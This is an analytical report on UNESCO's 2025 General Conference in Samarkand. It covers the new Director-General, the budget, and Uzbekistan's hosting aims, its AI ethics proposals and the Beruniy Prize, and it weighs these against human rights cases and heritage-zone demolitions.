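In India's statement to the conference, Ambassador Vishal V Sharma presented ethical AI, digital education and cultural heritage as parts of one agenda and summed up the country's focus as "education, ethics, and equity", according to Telecom Live's *At UNESCO meet, India calls for ethical AI, education access, heritage cooperation*. He tied this agenda to Viksit Bharat, the Indian government's plan to make India a developed country by 2047. The statement didn't change UNESCO's policy.

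Not every delegation made AI a high priority. MEXT's summary of Japan's speech covers education for sustainable development, disaster risk, ocean science and heritage, but does not mention AI.

### The new Director-General and the Executive Board

In October the Executive Board nominated Khaled El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, for Director-General by 55 votes to 2. The General Conference appointed him by secret ballot on 6 November, with 172 of the 174 votes cast, according to Kano. He took office on 15 November for a four-year term.

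The elections to the Executive Board the next day were more contentious. Russia, Ukraine, Romania and Moldova competed for three seats. Russia had lost its seat two years earlier and campaigned hard to regain it, and many European diplomats feared that it would succeed with votes from the global South. The other three countries each won more than 130 votes, and Russia won fewer than 100. Kano concluded that governments which don't side with the West in UNESCO's debates on Ukraine do not necessarily approve of Russia's actions. The secret ballot may have contributed to Russia's defeat, since UNESCO's votes on Ukraine are on the record.

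### A budget with the details missing

The General Conference approved a regular budget of $610,045,936 for 2026 and 2027. MEXT calls this a cut of 4.9 per cent. *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027 (Draft 43 C/5)*, a set of slides from UNESCO's ocean commission (IOC), labels the same total zero nominal growth, which normally means no change in cash terms. The two sources presumably use different baselines.

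UNESCO planned to spend $534.6 million, about 12 per cent less than the approved budget, according to the ocean commission's slides. The United States was leaving, and the member states wanted a detailed plan in case it did not pay its contributions. Türkiye, Botswana and Saint Lucia had complained at the Executive Board in October that the Secretariat had failed to produce a spending plan, according to Digital Watch.

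The General Conference still didn't settle the plan in Samarkand. As a one-off exception, it let the Executive Board decide how to divide the money between UNESCO's departments, with approval due in April 2026. Until then, an advance of $100 million would cover four months of salaries and other fixed costs.

The session therefore did not settle how much UNESCO would spend on AI, and neither MEXT nor the ocean commission gives a figure. The ocean commission's budget shows the kind of cut a department could face. The commission's planned spending fell by 23 per cent from the previous budget, to about $16.2 million. Staff costs rose slightly, so the money for everything else dropped from $9 million to $3.8 million. A similar cut to the AI ethics team would leave it with salaries but much less for workshops and consultants. However, outside donors pay for many of the country assessments, which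 gives that work some protection. AI ethics also had support among the member states. At the October meeting, Albania named it as one of the fields in which UNESCO had real authority and should concentrate its efforts.

### The resolutions on Palestine

The General Conference adopted four resolutions on Palestine, according to *UNESCO adopts four resolutions supporting Palestine at 43rd General Conference in Samarkand* (2025), a report by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The resolutions concern Jerusalem, the effect of the situation in Gaza on UNESCO's work, support for the education programmes of UNRWA (the UN agency for Palestinian refugees), and educational and cultural institutions in the occupied Palestinian territories.

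WAFA describes the votes as unanimous. The Malaysian newspaper The Star repeats this in *Unesco General Conference adopts four key resolutions on Palestine* (2025), but it relies on WAFA, so it isn't independent confirmation. Israel left UNESCO in 2018 and had no vote. WAFA published its report on 9 November, while the culture commission was still meeting, so it may describe approval in commission for at least some of the texts, as the first reports on neurotechnology did.

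## What did Uzbekistan want from hosting, and what has it obtained?

Uzbekistan wanted recognition for its president's reforms, a reputation as a go-between in world politics, and influence over UNESCO's agenda. It received warm thanks, a UNESCO prize that bears its name, and the chair of a heritage assembly. Its AI proposals have made less progress. An expert forum on AI ethics, planned for Tashkent in September 2026, does not appear to have taken place.

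### Recognition, a "bridge" and a say in UNESCO's agenda

In his opening speech, Mirziyoyev called the choice of Samarkand a "vivid manifestation of the high trust" that other member states had in the reforms of "New Uzbekistan", his government's slogan for the country under his rule. Before the session, the President of Uzbekistan's website had already credited the country with "growing authority", and *UNESCO Samarkand Summit*, from the Embassy of Uzbekistan in Belgium, uses the same phrase. The choice of venue is weak evidence for these claims, because the other members could accept Uzbekistan's offer without holding any opinion on its reforms.

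Mirziyoyev also offered his country as a "bridge of harmony between East and West, North and South". The role suits Uzbekistan, which does much of its trade with China and Russia and signed a partnership agreement with the European Union the month the conference opened. A UNESCO conference is a fairly safe place to play that role, because the host can welcome rival governments to talk about schools and monuments without taking sides in their wars. There is no sign, though, that Uzbekistan brought any rivals closer together, and Russia and Ukraine still fought over seats on the Executive Board.

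The third aim, influence over UNESCO's agenda, has a longer history. Mirziyoyev listed earlier texts that UNESCO bodies or conferences had adopted on Uzbekistan's initiative, including a 2021 resolution on cooperation in Central Asia, the "Khiva Process", and two Tashkent declarations, on early childhood education and on access to information. He also announced that a UNESCO-affiliated regional centre for early childhood education would open in Tashkent during the session. Tashkent had hosted UNESCO's world conference on early childhood education three years before, so Uzbekistan has some experience of turning a conference into a lasting institution.

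### The proposals and how far they have got

Mirziyoyev made 14 proposals in the speech, two of them about AI. The first was a model "School of Artificial Intelligence", which Uzbekistan was ready to set up with UNESCO. He gave no date, budget or location, and it isn't clear whether he meant one school or a programme for many. The President of Uzbekistan's summary calls it a pilot project, "Artificial Intelligence – School", which could be either. Aliakbarova's Euronews article, *Global delegates gather in Samarkand as Uzbekistan outlines reforms*, treats it as a single school. The government planned to introduce AI subjects in schools and universities from 2026 anyway, so it could do much of this without UNESCO.

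The other AI proposal was an International Expert Forum on Artificial Intelligence Ethics, under UNESCO's auspices, for universities, teacher-training institutions and research institutes from every continent. Mirziyoyev had already called for global ethical standards for AI use in April 2025, according to Kun.uz's *Shavkat Mirziyoyev proposes global ethical standards for artificial intelligence use* (2025). However, UNESCO's member states had agreed on such standards in 2021.

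Most of the other proposals were for new UNESCO bodies or for events that Uzbekistan would like to host. The last column of the table gives the latest publicly confirmed stage, so items marked "proposed" may have progressed since.

| Proposal | Place or date | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model "School of Artificial Intelligence" | Uzbekistan, no date | Proposed |
| International expert forum on AI ethics | Tashkent, September 2026 | Planning talks in March 2026; no sign that it took place |
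| UNESCO platform for the inclusive education of children with special needs | None given | Proposed |
| World summit on vocational education | None given | Proposed |
| International Day of Documentary Heritage | 19 November each year | Proposed |
| International Institute for Digital Heritage, within UNESCO | None given | Proposed |
| International handicrafts congress | Bukhara, 2027 | Not yet due |
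| UNESCO academy on women's leadership | None given | Proposed |
| Global forum of women leaders in education, culture and science | Samarkand, no date | Proposed |
| "UNESCO Ecological Capital" title for green cities | None given | Proposed |
| Executive Board resolution on heritage and climate change | None given | Proposed |
| International symposium on the same subject | Khiva, no date | Proposed |
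| International festival of children's cultural content | None given | Proposed |
| UNESCO strategy on media and information literacy | None given | Proposed |

The events on the list are easier to arrange, because Uzbekistan could pay for a congress or a festival itself and would need little from UNESCO beyond its name and a few speakers. A new institute inside UNESCO would need other governments' approval and a steady income. Mirziyoyev asked for one just as UNESCO was preparing to lose US funding, and he didn't say who would pay for it.

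### The forum planned for Tashkent

On 10 March 2026, Uzbek officials met online with staff from UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, including Dafna Feinholz, who had also worked on the neurotechnology recommendation. The forum's city and month had been chosen by then, but the two sides were still discussing its theme, format and participants, according to Dunyo's *Uzbekistan and UNESCO agree on preparatory measures for International Expert Forum* (2026). The headline suggests more agreement than the article reports, since the article ends with a mutual interest in "continuing a constructive dialogue". UzDaily's *Uzbekistan, UNESCO Plan International AI Ethics Forum* (2026) gives a similar account, probably from the same official source.

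There appear to be no reports in English, Russian or Uzbek that the forum took place. Uzbek media covered even the online planning meeting, so they would very likely have covered the forum itself. The organisers most likely postponed or cancelled it, though they may have held a small meeting under another name. Neither Uzbekistan nor UNESCO seems to have explained what happened.

One possible reason is a clash with UNESCO's own Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Saudi Arabia co-hosted in Riyadh that September. The organisers had announced it for 14 to 17 September (DevelopmentAid, *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*), but it opened on the 15th. Government officials, technology companies and researchers attended (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026).

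The Tashkent meeting was to have a more academic guest list than the Riyadh meeting, but the subject was much the same. The Riyadh meeting was meant to help countries apply the AI Ethics Recommendation, and in the March talks Uzbekistan and UNESCO had stressed that this text was important for Tashkent too. UNESCO's ethics staff would have had to support two international meetings in one month, and many of the researchers Uzbekistan wanted would have had to choose between them or travel twice.

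### The Beruniy Prize

The prize for research on AI ethics is Uzbekistan's most solid achievement in this field. It is named after Abu Rayhon Beruniy (al-Biruni), a scholar born in the tenth century in what is now Uzbekistan. Mirziyoyev signed a decree supporting it on 25 August 2023, and UNESCO's Executive Board approved it on 22 October 2024, according to Dunyo's *First laureates of the UNESCO–Uzbekistan "Abu Rayhon Beruni" Prize* (2025). The decree came about three months before the decision to hold the General Conference in Samarkand.

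UNESCO awards the prize every two years in three categories: individuals, joint research projects and research institutes. The criteria are broad and cover scientific achievements, practical initiatives and international cooperation. Each winner receives $30,000, a medal and a certificate. A pair of researchers counts as one winner, so the prize money totals $90,000 a round.

The first winners received their awards in Samarkand on 6 November 2025:

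- Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor of computer science at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, won the individual prize. He studies how algorithms affect democracy and social inequality, and once ran his government's information technology policy.
- Susan Perry, an American human rights expert, and Claudia Roda, an Italian computer scientist, won for joint research. They work at the American University of Paris on privacy, surveillance, digital inclusion and education, with a focus on young people.
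- The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, under Professor Lan Xue, won the institutional prize. It organises an international forum on AI governance and a training camp for young people.

None of the winners is Uzbek, and all were already established in the field. That makes the prize more credible than one a government uses to reward its own researchers. But the choice was fairly safe, since Perry and Roda already held a UNESCO Chair, a title UNESCO gives to university teams that work with it.

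The Uzbekistan Art and Culture Development Foundation supported the prize ceremony, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Partners Award Prize to Promote Ethical AI Innovation*. Neither that account nor Dunyo's names the source of the prize money. Governments usually fund the UNESCO prizes that carry their countries' names, so the Uzbek state presumably funds this one.

Dunyo calls the award the first in the UN system for the ethics of AI, which may well be true, though the category is narrow. UzDaily's *Samarkand Hosts First UNESCO–Uzbekistan Al-Biruni Prize Ceremony* reported that Azoulay described ethics at the ceremony as "not a brake but a guiding star" for innovation. The prize rewards research and places no obligation on Uzbekistan's own use of AI. Its main value to the government is probably that UNESCO will link the country's name with AI ethics every two years, with the next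 award due in 2027.

### What the vote of thanks amounts to

On the last day, 13 November, the General Conference adopted by consensus a vote of thanks to the people and government of Uzbekistan. The foreign ministry's account, which appears above the full text on the Government of Uzbekistan's website, is more flattering than the text in several places.

The delegates thanked the Uzbek people and authorities, and Mirziyoyev in particular, for their support, "gracious presence and attention to the needs of the General Conference". In the ministry's version, they thanked the president for his "personal participation in organizing and conducting" the conference. The delegates also said that Uzbekistan's "cultural treasures" had helped to promote mutual understanding "among delegations", which the ministry changed to say that Uzbekistan itself had contributed to international solidarity and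 trust. The ministry also called the vote international recognition of the country's work for tolerance and peace worldwide. The delegates' text contains no such recognition and does not mention the president's reforms.

The ministry says this resolution thanking Uzbekistan was the first of its kind in UNESCO's history. That is very doubtful if it means that no other host had received one, because conferences routinely thank their hosts and eight earlier sessions had met outside Paris. The ministry doesn't compare the resolution with any from those sessions. It may have been the first such vote of thanks to Uzbekistan, since the country had never hosted the conference before.

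Another supposed result of the session, the "Spirit of Samarkand", comes from Mirziyoyev's opening speech, which he gave before the delegates had done any work. Two weeks later, the ministry said it was confident that this spirit would continue to guide UNESCO.

The better evidence of success is about logistics. According to Xodjiyev, the Secretariat's March 2026 report found that the session had met UNESCO's requirements and raised its profile. Diplomats from several countries also thanked Uzbekistan for its hospitality. There is little reason to doubt that the conference was well run, even though the account comes from a state agency, but that is little evidence about the host's domestic reforms.

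### News coverage in partnership with the state

Some of the favourable international coverage came from a partnership with the host. Euronews, a European news channel, labelled its video *Uzbequistão revela iniciativas no domínio da educação e da IA* (2025) as made in partnership with Uzbekistan's Agency of Information and Mass Communications, a state body. The label doesn't show how much the agency paid or whether it approved the script. Aliakbarova's article for Euronews also carries a partnership label.

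The video's narrator lists Mirziyoyev's proposals and describes hosting as a chance for Uzbekistan to show "how heritage and reform can shape global conversation". The video includes praise from foreign guests but no criticism. The narrator also wrongly says the session adopted new norms on "AI and neurotechnology ethics", when only the neurotechnology standard was new. Aliakbarova similarly mentions final resolutions on "AI governance".

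Her article ends with a quotation she attributes to the president "in closing": "Samarkand is not only a venue. It is a message." The official text of his opening address does not include this line. He may have said it on another occasion, but readers should be careful about quoting it from the article alone.

### Prosecutions and free expression

Amnesty International, by contrast, notes in *The State of the World's Human Rights; Uzbekistan 2025* that the UNESCO session and Uzbekistan's agreement with the EU both went ahead despite concerns about the country's compliance with human rights standards. Freedom of expression is the most relevant of these concerns, since promoting it is part of UNESCO's job.

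Courts convicted at least 30 people in 2025 of spreading "separatist" propaganda online, according to Amnesty. Many such cases stem from protests in 2022 in Karakalpakstan, an autonomous republic in the west of the country. One defendant, Dastan Uzakov, had posted Instagram clips from the trial of Dauletmurat Tazhimuratov, a lawyer and editor from the region. The trial was public and the national media covered it. Uzakov said he only wanted "likes". He received a five-year non-custodial sentence, and the authorities confiscated his phone.

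Abdurakhmon Tashanov, who heads one of Uzbekistan's few registered human rights organisations, lost a civil case in May 2025 over a Facebook post. He had written it in reply to two law lecturers who accused him of undermining trust in the courts. The judge ordered him to apologise publicly and pay them 50 million soums (about $4,000), according to *Human Rights Defenders Targeted in Uzbekistan*. Amnesty reports that in the same month the authorities damaged the chip in the journalist Sharifa Madrakhimova's passport to stop her from collecting a human rights award in Ireland.

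These cases bear on Mirziyoyev's proposal for a UNESCO media literacy strategy that would protect young people from manipulation and teach them to think analytically. Young Uzbeks who apply that training to their own government may face the laws used against Uzakov.

The government has answered some of the wider allegations. In June 2025 it denied to UN experts that it had violated Tazhimuratov's rights. He is serving a 16-year sentence, and his lawyer says other prisoners have repeatedly beaten him.

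### The demolitions in Samarkand

The sharpest criticism came from UN human rights experts. As the session opened, they issued a statement about the demolition of an entire neighbourhood in Samarkand's World Heritage zone, near the mausoleum of the medieval theologian al-Maturidi. AKIpress' *UN warns UNESCO and Uzbekistan over unlawful evictions in Samarkand's heritage zone* (2025) reports that the demolition, in May 2025, displaced more than 1,200 people, most of them Multoni, a local Roma community.

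The experts said the government had not drawn up a resettlement plan with the residents before the demolition. They cited reports that local authorities cut off gas and electricity to force families out, and that a lawyer for one homeowner faced threats and detention. Some people received compensation, but too little to buy a similar home in central Samarkand. The World Heritage Committee, the group of states that decides which sites belong on the list, had repeatedly called for a halt to demolition and new construction in the city.

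Uzbekistan's Agency for Cultural Heritage had defended the project before the demolition. UzDaily reported the agency as saying that the houses belonged to 217 people, that all the owners would receive compensation and that none of the buildings was a heritage site. The agency also said that it carried out projects in World Heritage areas together with UNESCO's World Heritage Centre. Its figure is consistent with 1,200 residents, since 217 owners and their families could easily add up to that many people. However, its argument about the buildings is incomplete, because a house without protected status can still stand in a protected zone. The claim of cooperation also looks weak, because the government reportedly submitted a heritage impact assessment only after most of the homes had been demolished.

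In June 2025, three UN experts wrote to the government about the evictions. The government had not replied by the end of the year, according to Amnesty.

The experts also blamed UNESCO. They noted that it had no official guidelines against forced evictions at heritage sites and accused it of being more likely to delist a site because a bridge spoils the view than because residents are removed. They were probably referring to Dresden, whose Elbe valley lost its World Heritage status in 2009 because of a new bridge. UNESCO doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the statement.

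Balakrishnan Rajagopal, then the UN's special rapporteur on housing, visited Uzbekistan in August 2024, the year before the conference, and asked UNESCO to help protect residents' rights as Samarkand prepared for it, according to Kun.uz's *UN expert criticizes Uzbekistan's urban planning for lack of public participation* (2024). His later report to the UN covered forced evictions across the country, and Amnesty highlights its finding that courts favoured developers.

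UNESCO sometimes criticises Uzbekistan openly. In March 2024 it told Eurasianet that the government had broken a promise not to demolish or build near the historic parts of Bukhara until the two sides had agreed on a master plan. The dispute over a large tourist complex there was still going on two years later, when the project's main developer ran into financial trouble, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Bukhara Demolitions Resurface as Developer Faces Financial Trouble* (2026). Demolition also remained an issue in Samarkand after the conference. Hahn (2026), in *Uzbekistan*, a video report for the German broadcaster DW, described whole neighbourhoods being cleared for pilgrimage and tourist complexes.

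Uzbekistan still gained a prominent role in world heritage. On 11 November 2025, less than two weeks after the experts' statement, the World Heritage Convention's member countries chose Gayane Umerova to chair their next General Assembly. The choice was unanimous, according to Dunyo's *Uzbekistan elected Chair of the 25th General Assembly of the States Parties* (2025). Umerova runs Uzbekistan's National Commission for UNESCO and the foundation that supported the Beruniy Prize ceremony. The position gives her no control over Samarkand's case, because the World Heritage Committee, not the Assembly, rules on individual sites.
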